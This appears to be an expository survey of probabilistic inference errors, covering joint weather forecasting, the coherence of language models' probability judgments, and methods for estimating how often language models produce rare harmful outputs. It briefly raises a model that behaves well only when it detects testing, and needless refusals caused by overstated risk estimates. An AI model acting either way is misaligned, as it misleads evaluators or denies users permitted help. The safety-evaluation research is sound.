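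k̂ can miss errors in joint answers, as the two Gaussian quantities with a correlation of 0.9 show. With unlimited draws, k̂ would be 0.90 for the product that minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which is a clear warning. For the product of the correct marginals it would be 0.47, which counts as good, even though that product understates the probability that both quantities exceed 2 by a factor of 26. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) found a similar failure and recommends using k̂ only to decide whether reweighting will work. Reweighting could correct the product of marginals, but the low k̂ doesn't show that the unweighted approximation is accurate. Like other checks that use the same draws, k̂ can also miss a whole group of hypotheses.

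### A weather model that learned joint structure from marginals

Training on marginals does not always produce poor joint predictions. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, present FGN, a Google DeepMind model that generates many possible forecasts. During training, it produces two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, for each place and variable, and compares them with the actual value y:

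(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|)/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2.

The first part penalizes forecasts far from the truth, and the second rewards variety between them. The correct marginal distribution gets the lowest score on average. The score includes no comparison between places, so separate models for each place could minimize it without capturing any dependence between places.

Alet and colleagues tested joint structure by scoring the average and maximum of each variable over regions from 120 to 3,828 kilometres across. If a model treated neighbouring places as independent, its errors would largely cancel in a regional average, making the forecast overconfident. They compared FGN with GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model trained on the joint distribution of the next weather state. FGN's scores were 8.7% better for regional averages, 7.5% better for regional maximums, and 4.8% better for wind speed, which depends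 on two separately predicted components.

FGN is a larger model than GenCast and combines four separately trained networks, which could explain some of the improvement. But a smaller version with a single network and no training on multi-step forecasts still beat GenCast on almost every measure.

The likely explanation is that FGN uses a shared random input, much like the epistemic index. For a given starting state and network, its forecasts differ only because of 32 random numbers at each step, which affect all 87 million output values. Alet and colleagues speculate that, with so few numbers, the easiest way for the model to get every marginal right is to learn how the weather in different places varies together. They stress that this is not guaranteed, and some of FGN's maps contain a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the model's internal grid.

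The problem persists in a successor that uses the same approach. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, explain that training on marginals lets the model "cheat" on how values vary together. Individual forecasts of rainfall contain hexagonal patterns. In the output for weather stations, a single forecast tends to be too warm or too cold across the whole globe, and this bias changes abruptly every six hours, when the model draws new random numbers. The marginal statistics are largely free of these faults, so a user could trust the probability that a town will be above 30°C at noon more than the probability of a sudden temperature change from one hour to the next.

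*STIPP* (2026), a study of forecasts for the French Alps, also notes mounting evidence that the approach performs well for weather despite its lack of theoretical guarantees. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that such forecasts can be accurate at each point but jointly inconsistent, and adds a training penalty that compares patterns at different spatial scales.

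The joint tests mostly cover ordinary weather. Rasp and colleagues found no systematic loss of skill when they scored rainfall over larger regions, but they tested rainfall probabilities only at thresholds of up to 4 millimetres in six hours, because heavier rain was too rare to score reliably. Alet and colleagues tested temperatures and wind speeds above the 99.99th percentile, but only at individual places. Neither test measures how well the models predict extreme weather in several places at once.

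## Are language models' stated probabilities consistent with one another?

Often they are not, and questions that link several events tend to show the largest gaps. Unlike joint calibration, coherence can be tested before anything has happened, because the rules of probability fix how answers to related questions must fit together:

- Complements: P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- Conjunctions: P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1.
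- The law of total probability: P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where exactly one of the possibilities z is true.

The conjunction rule is loose. If A and B each have a probability of 0.6, any answer from 0.2 to 0.6 passes.

An incoherent forecaster gives different probabilities for the same event when the question is split up differently. Suppose a factory will stop a pump if its probability of failing this month is above 25%. When an engineer asks for this probability directly, the forecaster says 20%. When she asks about the bearing, it gives a 40% chance that the bearing is worn, with a 50% chance of failure if it is and 10% if it isn't, which implies a 26% chance of failure overall. When she asks about servicing, it gives a 70% chance that the pump has been serviced, with a 10% chance of failure if it has and 30% if it hasn't, which implies 16%. Only the bearing question gives a probability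 above 25%, so the factory stops the pump only if she asks that one.

In an early study, Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into expressions that should equal zero, including these two:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

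P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The first expression has as many positive terms as negative ones, and such expressions averaged near zero. The second has one more positive term than negative terms, and expressions like it came out too high. People's answers show the same pattern. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

### Measuring incoherence by guaranteed profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat a model's probabilities as market prices and calculate how much a trader could win for certain. Under their trading rule, moving the price of an event from F to p earns ln(p/F) if the event happens and ln[(1 − p)/(1 − F)] if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its complement, a trader can move the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 and gain 0.01 whatever happens. For prices F and G on an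 event and its complement, the best guaranteed profit is

−2 ln[√(F(1 − G)) + √((1 − F)G)].

The sum of prices of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but these prices give a profit of 0.057 because the logarithm penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters built on 2024 models, counting any profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of complement checks and 24% of conjunction checks, perhaps partly because the conjunction rule is looser. A stricter check requires P(A) times P(B | A) to equal P(A and B). The model failed it 41% of the time on these questions and 66% of the time on questions drawn from news articles.

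Forecasters that violated this stricter check more also tended to make less accurate forecasts. The correlation between violations and forecasting error was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions, compared with 0.60 and −0.36 for the complement check. The sample of forecasters was small, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

When Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's answers with the trader's corrected prices, the answers became more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but not reliably on others, and accuracy did not reliably improve. A forecaster can pass the complement check by answering 50% to every question. Larger models can look more coherent partly because their answers are confident but degenerate, according to *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026). In the same paper, moving a model's probabilities to the nearest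 coherent set raised accuracy on negated statements from 53% to 61%, but lowered it on paraphrases from 50% to 47%.

Joint questions make the inconsistency worse. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns. One model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to either one. A trader who bets a third of a unit on each of the two parts and a third against the combination makes 0.011 units whatever happens. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2, although the models were about equally accurate.

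Adding questions that linked two stocks raised the profit against GPT-OSS-120B by 0.0024, more than the entire profit when the questions covered one stock. Extra questions can only help the trader, so some increase was likely. But Andrews and Sarkar also found less coherence for more closely related events when they kept the number of questions fixed. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

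### When the answer depends on something hidden

With LawZero's proposed Predictor in mind, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether the stated probabilities of seven models current in October 2026 satisfy the law of total probability. Each model answered the same 1,590 single-question prompts in separate calls, so it could not see its other answers.

In one item, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from records of past reports. The correct probability that one of them, a newspaper, is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the probability of closure is

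0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked each model for the probability of closure and for each number on the left. The residual is the log-odds of the model's stated probability of closure minus the log-odds of the probability calculated from those numbers, where the log-odds of p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is a difference of about 2.5 percentage points.

The four families of items were source items like this one, inspection logs with three possible faults, tables of counts for questions about cause and effect, and claims adapted from HoVer, a fact-checking dataset. The claims used invented names so that models could not answer from memory, and each claim was true only if all its parts were true. Every family except the tables also had a version that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers.

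A residual may mean only that a model's answers change with the wording. Potash therefore asked some of the items in three wordings. If the residuals are +0.3, 0 and −0.3, the model is unstable but coherent on average. If all three are +0.3, the incoherence is persistent. The study estimates the persistent part as

persistent² = average of r̄² − σ²/3,

where r̄ is an item's average residual over the three wordings and σ² is the variance between wordings. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains after averaging three answers.

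| Model | Mean residual | Persistent part | Wording noise | Average lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | +0.01 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 4,400 |
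| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | +0.14 | 1,100 |

The mean residual ignores signs. A positive lean means direct answers tend to be higher than combined ones. The average gap ranged from 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol to 6.1 for Haiku. The persistent part was clearly above zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. Gemini and GLM had the same mean residual, but averaging many answers would remove most of GLM's incoherence and leave much of Gemini's.

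All seven models were almost perfectly coherent when the prompt stated every number and there was no conjunction. Describing a problem in words caused little incoherence by itself, since six of the seven had mean residuals of 0.11 or less on fault diagnosis described in words. The residuals were much larger for conjunctions described in words, ranging from 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.80 for Haiku, with Gemini at 0.64.

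The direction of the inconsistency on conjunctions also differed between models. For conjunctions described in words, DeepSeek's direct answers averaged 0.19 above its combined ones, while Gemini's averaged 0.32 below. Most of the persistent incoherence varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from a model's answers would not remove it.

Within individual models, the rank correlation between the size of the residual and the error of the direct answer ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. This link is partly arithmetic, because when two answers to the same question differ, at least one must be wrong, but the residual does not show which. When the two differed by more than 0.5, the combined answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

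Probabilities given after longer reasoning were not more coherent. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but they differ from the others in many other ways, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. The wording with the longest reasoning yielded probabilities that were neither more nor less coherent.

The mean residuals come from only 90 items, and the estimates of persistent incoherence from only 57. The interval for Opus runs from 0 to 0.14, so its estimate of zero does not show that Opus is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. The models also ran at different reasoning settings, and Potash tried only one phrasing of the conditional questions.

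### Why do people rate a conjunction above one of its parts?

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. In some versions of their experiment, more than 80% of people committed the conjunction fallacy by ranking "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller".

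Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose that people follow the rules of probability but make random mistakes in counting. Suppose someone estimates a probability by counting remembered episodes. A fraction P of them contain the event, and the person misreads each episode with probability d. The count then includes a fraction 1 − d of the episodes with the event and a fraction d of those without it, so the average estimate is

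P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d − 2dP.

This moves every estimate towards one half. The estimates for an event and its complement still add up to 1 on average, because one is too high by as much as the other is too low. The errors cancel in Zhu and Griffiths's first expression but leave an excess of d in the second.

The excess grows with the number of parts into which a question is split. The estimates for n mutually exclusive events add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate that any one of them occurs. If d is 2% and there are 20 events, the excess is 38 percentage points. The effect on a rare joint event is even larger in relative terms, since an event with a probability of one in a million gets an average estimate of about 2%.

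A conjunction's average estimate is never higher than that of either of its parts, but single estimates vary. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes contain A, 9 contain both A and B, and d is 10%. The average estimates are 18% for A and 17.2% for the conjunction, and the conjunction gets the higher estimate about 38% of the time. In this model, that rate can't exceed 50%. Costello and Watts argue that the rate of over 80% came from the original task's confusing features, and that better-controlled experiments give rates between 10% and 50%.

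The Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020, assumes accurate counting but few samples. A person imagines N cases, finds the event in x of them, and adjusts the result with a prior of strength β, giving the estimate (x + β)/(N + 2β). If the underlying probability is P, the average estimate is

(NP + β)/(N + 2β).

Setting d = β/(N + 2β) turns this into Costello and Watts's formula, so average answers alone can't distinguish the two accounts. The Bayesian Sampler can explain errors that remain after averaging if people draw fewer samples for conjunctions. Suppose A has a probability of 5%, A and B together have a probability of 4%, and β is 1. With ten samples for A and four for the conjunction, the average estimates are 12.5% for A and 19% for the conjunction.

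In 2017, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman proposed that people consider too few hypotheses, moving at random from one to the next like a short Markov chain. Suppose there are six kinds of electrical fault, each with a probability of 5%, for a total of 30%. Someone who thinks of only two kinds may put the total near 10%, but would give answers that add up to about 30% if asked about each kind separately. Naming a few unlikely kinds can instead lower the estimate, by drawing attention away from likelier ones.

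Psychologists still disagree about the cause. *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2025) presents a rival theory in which considering one event changes how a person judges the next. This theory predicted the answers of 1,451 people better than the Bayesian Sampler did.

### Do language models err for the same reason?

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that language models might judge probabilities as people do, because learning to predict the next word resembles Bayesian inference. They report that their results fit both the noise account and the Bayesian Sampler, but note that answering 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern of errors. Language models could also pick up human errors from the text people wrote, without any counting or sampling of their own.

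*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) allows a more detailed test of the noise account. It reports two systems' answers about 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. One system, Jev, is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Under the noise account, the total should be 1 + d, so d is about 0.14. The account then predicts that answers to "Is it either of the other two labels?" will be 0.047 too low on average, and they were 0.043 too low. It makes the same prediction for "Is it not this label?", which describes the same event, but those answers were 0.007 too high.

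Jev's answers also varied too little to come from a few samples. Five samples and a flat prior (β = 1) would give the right total, but two such estimates would differ by 0.16 on average for a label with a probability of one third, and by 0.06 for a label with a probability of 5%. Jev's repeated answers differed by only 0.012. A much larger sample with a much stronger prior would fit, but then the error would no longer come from having few samples.

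The other system, the open model Qwen3.8-27B, erred in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues took its probabilities from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes", and its probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71. No misreading rate can produce this, because d would have to be negative. Its probabilities for an event and its negation also fell short of 1, by 0.26 on average. When the model wrote out its probabilities instead, they exceeded 1 by 0.05. The error therefore depends partly on how a tester obtains the probabilities.

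In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 the same questions about the 2020 US election that 553 people had answered. GPT-5 rated a conjunction as more likely than at least one of its parts in 18.8% of cases, compared with 58.5% for people. People rated the conjunction as more likely than both parts in 37% of their errors, and GPT-5 did so in 0.5% of its errors.

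GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events added up to a total that differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.25 for people. If GPT-5 had estimated each probability separately from a few noisy samples, its totals would have varied much more. But it could see its last seven answers, so it may have calculated some probabilities by subtracting an earlier one from 1. Imannezhad and colleagues conclude that its errors are structured differently from people's, but caution that there may have been too few errors to tell.

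Results on the best-known conjunction problems can be misleading. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found that Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original task but incorrectly in all 500 runs of an edited version. Costello and Watts's model can't explain an error that occurs every time. The Bayesian Sampler could explain it if Jev drew fewer samples for the conjunction and none of the samples contained the event, but then Jev should have made the same mistake on the original task. Jev may have learned the answer to the original task in training. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases. Yet when the test was whether their probabilities rise or fall correctly as a stated amount changes, about 30% of their answers moved the wrong way.

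Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found that asking a model for several weighted estimates of a probability made its answers less accurate, while spelling out the arithmetic made them almost exact. When a model writes five estimates in one response, the earlier ones are in its context as it writes the later ones, so they are not independent samples. The loss of accuracy is therefore not clear evidence against the sampling account, which predicts that more samples help.

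A better experiment would use new conjunctions and ask about each part and each combination many times, in separate calls and several wordings. If the cause is counting noise that affects the conjunction and its parts equally, the conjunction should get a higher estimate than a part less than half the time, and the error should disappear when the estimates are averaged. If the cause is a small sample, the answers should vary as much as expected for the sample size implied by their pull towards one half. If the model considers too few hypotheses, listing likely examples should raise its answers and listing unlikely ones should lower them.

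Potash's items could provide another test. Suppose a hidden fact has probability q, and X has probability a if the fact is true and b if it is false. With the same d for every question, both the noise account and the Bayesian Sampler predict that the direct answer will exceed the combined one by an average of

d(1 − 2d)(1 − 2q)(b − a).

For the textile plant, where d is 10%, this is one percentage point. If the newspaper were more likely to be careful than careless, the sign would reverse. Both accounts therefore predict persistent gaps that vary from item to item. Potash found such gaps but did not test whether they follow this formula.

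## How can the probability of a rare model failure be estimated?

A tester can use a language model's behaviour or internal activity to estimate how often it will fail in some rare way, because the model's own stated probabilities are too unreliable. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) posed this estimation as a problem whose answers researchers can check. The tester picks a distribution of inputs and an unwanted output that is too rare for ordinary sampling to detect, then estimates how often a random input produces that output.

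A failure rate of one in a billion can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure that affects one message in a billion would happen two or three times a day, and one that affects one in a million would happen about 2,500 times. Even a single failure may be too many if an AI agent can delete a company's database. Wu and Hilton say that inputs that are rare in testing can become common later, especially if attackers look for them.

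Wu and Hilton tested three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always output the highest-scoring next token. The inputs are strings of 21 to 34 tokens, nearly all drawn independently at random from sources such as English words or hexadecimal characters. The "failure" is a particular next token, harmless in itself. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each of eight kinds, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,536 runs, so plain sampling would almost always return zero.

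### Searching for inputs that trigger the output

Wu and Hilton use importance sampling, drawing inputs from distributions that make the target token more likely. One version measures how much each possible input token tends to raise the target's score. If a token raises it by s, the method multiplies that token's probability by exp(s/T), where T is an adjustable setting, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With T equal to 1, a token that raises the score by 2 becomes about seven times as likely before rescaling.

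This version still draws each token independently, so it can miss outputs that depend on a combination of tokens, such as two matching tokens at the end. Another version takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those that give the target a high score. The random walk did better on the four-layer model but worse on the one-layer model.

Both versions return exactly zero if none of the inputs they draw produces the target, which often happens with the rarest tokens. For some outputs, no feasible search would find such an input, even though the probability is easy to estimate. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but we can estimate that code's probability as 1 in 2^256 by treating the codes as random.

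### Recombining parts of activations

Wu and Hilton's Quadratic Logit Decomposition, or QLD, avoids the search by using the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its output. It works in five steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the model converts them into token scores.
2. Rescale the activations so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated.
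3. Find the direction in which the smallest change from the average activation would produce the target token.
4. Split each activation into a part along that direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder, and report the share of combinations that produce the target.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the parts lets a program count the successes without checking each combination. The benefit is greatest when the part and the remainder contribute equally to the output. If they are also independent and Gaussian, detecting a one-in-a-billion output takes about 32,000 inputs instead of a billion. If the remainder contributes twice as much as the part, it takes about 100,000. If only one of them affects the output, recombining doesn't help.

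Step 5 treats the part and the remainder as independent, but step 2 only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose two components are each extreme on 1 input in 1,000, with random and independent signs, and the output occurs when both are extreme and positive. The components are uncorrelated because their positive and negative products cancel. The output's true probability is 1 in 4,000 if they are always extreme on the same inputs and zero if they are never extreme together, but recombining gives 1 in 4 million in both cases.

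When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more inputs, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. QLD assumes independence, and adding inputs cannot remove the error this causes.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multilevel splitting to the same models. This method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. Let s be the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so the model outputs the target when s is above zero. For rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

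P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The program fits a distribution to recorded activations and begins with 2,000 activations. It sets the threshold so that the top 40% pass, discards the rest, and copies those that passed until there are 2,000 again. It then uses a random walk to move the copies apart, keeping any from falling below the threshold. The program repeats these steps until the threshold reaches zero, then multiplies the fractions that passed to estimate the probability of failure.

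Estimating the probability of a one-in-a-billion event means multiplying about 23 factors. If each factor is 10% too low, the estimate is about 11 times too low. If the errors are about 10% but have random signs, the estimate is typically off by a factor of only 1.6. Chance variation among 2,000 independent activations would produce an error of about 3% in each factor and 13% in the estimate.

The actual errors were much larger and mostly systematic. Repeated runs on the same token typically varied by no more than about 26%, but across tokens the errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Parulekar and Liu trace the worst underestimates to the fitted distribution. If its tails are too thin, it gives extreme activations too little probability, which lowers the later factors together.

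They tested this on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs. With a Gaussian distribution, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 8% for the heavier-tailed distribution from their main tests. The heavier-tailed distribution still treats the rescaled components as independent, so it is also a factorized approximation. When they let the components share a heavy tail, none of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low. Even a distribution that fits well could include activations that no real text would produce.

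### Which method is best depends on the penalty

QLD's estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting's estimates were closer to the true values on average but sometimes far too low. The choice between the two therefore depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

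p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted every estimate with a fitted curve. They fitted a separate curve for each method and kind of input, using the true probabilities of the tokens. A tester who doesn't know the true probabilities could not make this adjustment.

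Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss, removes the need for it:

loss = p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5 it penalizes them almost equally, and at higher values it penalizes underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it is the Itakura–Saito loss. An optional factor gives more weight to the rarest events.

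The table gives the average losses. They are comparable only between methods with the same α.

| Layers | α | Importance sampling, independent tokens | Importance sampling, random walk | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
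| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

Splitting does best when α is 1.5, although it nearly ties with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD does best when α is 2. To see how the order can reverse, suppose method A's estimates are always 30 times too high, while method B's are exactly right on 99 tokens and 3,000 times too low on one. Raising α from 1.5 to 2 lowers A's average loss from 7.3 to 2.4 but raises B's, which comes entirely from that one token, from 1.1 to 30.

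Importance sampling did better than QLD in Wu and Hilton's comparison but much worse in Parulekar and Liu's. Parulekar and Liu did not adjust the estimates, so every estimate of zero received the full penalty, and they corrected a programming error that had made QLD less accurate. The penalty for a zero depends heavily on ε, but the comparison between QLD and splitting barely changed when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

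The new rule still needs the true probabilities to calculate the loss, which are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference probability has a typical error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at an α of 1.5. It still beat QLD on all three models for tokens with probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million, where the reference values are more reliable.

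### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic researchers, forecasts how risk grows with the number of queries. Most deployed models generate text partly at random, so each query has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. The researchers measure this probability for a few hundred queries and extrapolate from the ten highest values.

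Let Q(n) be the level that only 1 query in n exceeds. The method assumes that for large n,

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to those ten values. Suppose the level for 1 query in 100 is about 2 in a billion, and the level for 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 22,000. Then −ln Q has halved, from 20 to 10. If it halves again with each tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 will have about a 1 in 150 chance of producing harm, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1 in 12 chance. A small test in which nothing goes wrong can therefore precede a large deployment in which something probably will.

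The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues rescale the probabilities and assume the Gumbel pattern. They motivate this choice by analogy with how language models improve with more training. The analogy is suggestive but does not prove that the pattern holds.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and the corresponding base models. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances and used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of that answer.

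The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the measured values, instead of only the top ten, was too low 72% of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole responses and looked for key information in them, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

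These tests drew the measured queries and the later ones from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers adapt. Even with the same source, the method could fail if the riskiest queries are of a different kind from the rest. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 contains a phrase that nearly always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries will miss that phrase 99% of the time, and its ten riskiest queries will then give no information about it.

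A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would cause the same problem. Wu and Hilton suggest looking for such behaviour with a very broad distribution of inputs, one that gives at least a small probability to any input the model might receive in use. Failures could be very rare on that distribution, so this would require a reliable way to estimate low probabilities.

### Do the methods work on frontier models?

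Parulekar and Liu say their method has not been tested at modern scale. The method also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each target token. Both methods need access to activations, which developers have but most outside testers do not. Both have so far estimated only the probability of a single token.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a certain kind of response when sampled at random on a fixed prompt. They use importance sampling, drawing responses from a copy of the model that is altered to make that kind of response more common. They weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This weight is a product with one factor per token, and harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, so small differences between the two models multiply.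 If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the copy does, the response gets a weight of about 17,000. The training therefore limits how far the copy departs from the original.

Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, they made each estimate from 128 samples after training. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference probability. On the events they could verify best, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting training. They did not try larger models, because checking the estimates takes so many samples.

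Liu and colleagues instead apply splitting to unfinished responses, without training. At intervals, their program sorts the responses into groups, copies some from sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts the responses' weights to keep each group's total weight the same, so the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups.

In a test on a model with 33 million parameters, the estimated probability of a toxic story was about 1 in 80,000. With 14,336 responses per run, plain sampling would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time. When toxicity scores alone determined the groups, splitting gave zero in only 6% of runs, but it would have needed 2.6 times as many responses as plain sampling to be equally accurate. A method that rarely gives zero can therefore still be inaccurate. The best version of splitting, which also used the model's activations,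 needed about half as many responses as plain sampling for the same accuracy.

They also tested harmful answers from two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The events they report for the 8-billion-parameter model had probabilities between about 1 in 400 and 1 in 26, high enough to check by plain sampling.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 using only prompts and responses, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. For these two models, they measured only the risk of excessively long answers. The prompts come from a formula that turns random numbers into strings of tokens, and the estimated probabilities depend on the formula. They say their results allow controlled comparisons between models but do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. They note that OpenAI's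 simulations of deployment use more realistic conversations but cannot measure very rare events precisely.

None of these studies checks a one-in-a-billion estimate on a frontier model under realistic use. Checking one to within about 10% by plain sampling would take around 100 billion responses, or 40 days of ChatGPT's reported traffic. QLD's overestimates grew as the tokens became rarer, so a method that a developer finds accurate on more common failures may be less accurate on rarer ones.

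## What do these errors mean for safety decisions?

A simple safety rule blocks an action when the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. An inference error changes the decision only if it moves the estimate across that threshold. An error of at most a factor of ten can therefore change the decision only when the correct probability is within a factor of ten of the threshold. But an approximation that drops a hypothesis can produce a much larger error.

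Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and the threshold is 1 in 1,000. The tank behind the valve is clean with probability 0.99, in which case opening it causes an accident with probability 0.0001. With probability 0.01 the tank is contaminated, and the chance of an accident is 0.5. The probability of harm is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0051,

so the rule blocks the action. If the system's approximation drops the contamination hypothesis, the estimate falls to 0.0001 and the rule approves it.

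An approximation that drops the hypothesis can still look accurate, because dropping it adds only 0.01 nats to the reverse KL divergence, the measure that most variational inference minimizes. A system that averages over 100 independent samples from the exact posterior would miss the contamination 37% of the time.

Overstating the probability of harm causes needless refusals. Suppose an inspection lowers the probability of contamination to 1 in 10,000. The probability of harm is now 0.00015, so the rule should approve the action. But if the system gives every hypothesis at least 1%, to avoid ruling out the truth, it still calculates 0.0051 and refuses.

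A threshold of 1 in 1,000 makes sense if the harm from an accident is 1,000 times the benefit of the action. Measured in units of that benefit, the mistaken approval loses 4.1 on average and the needless refusal loses 0.85.

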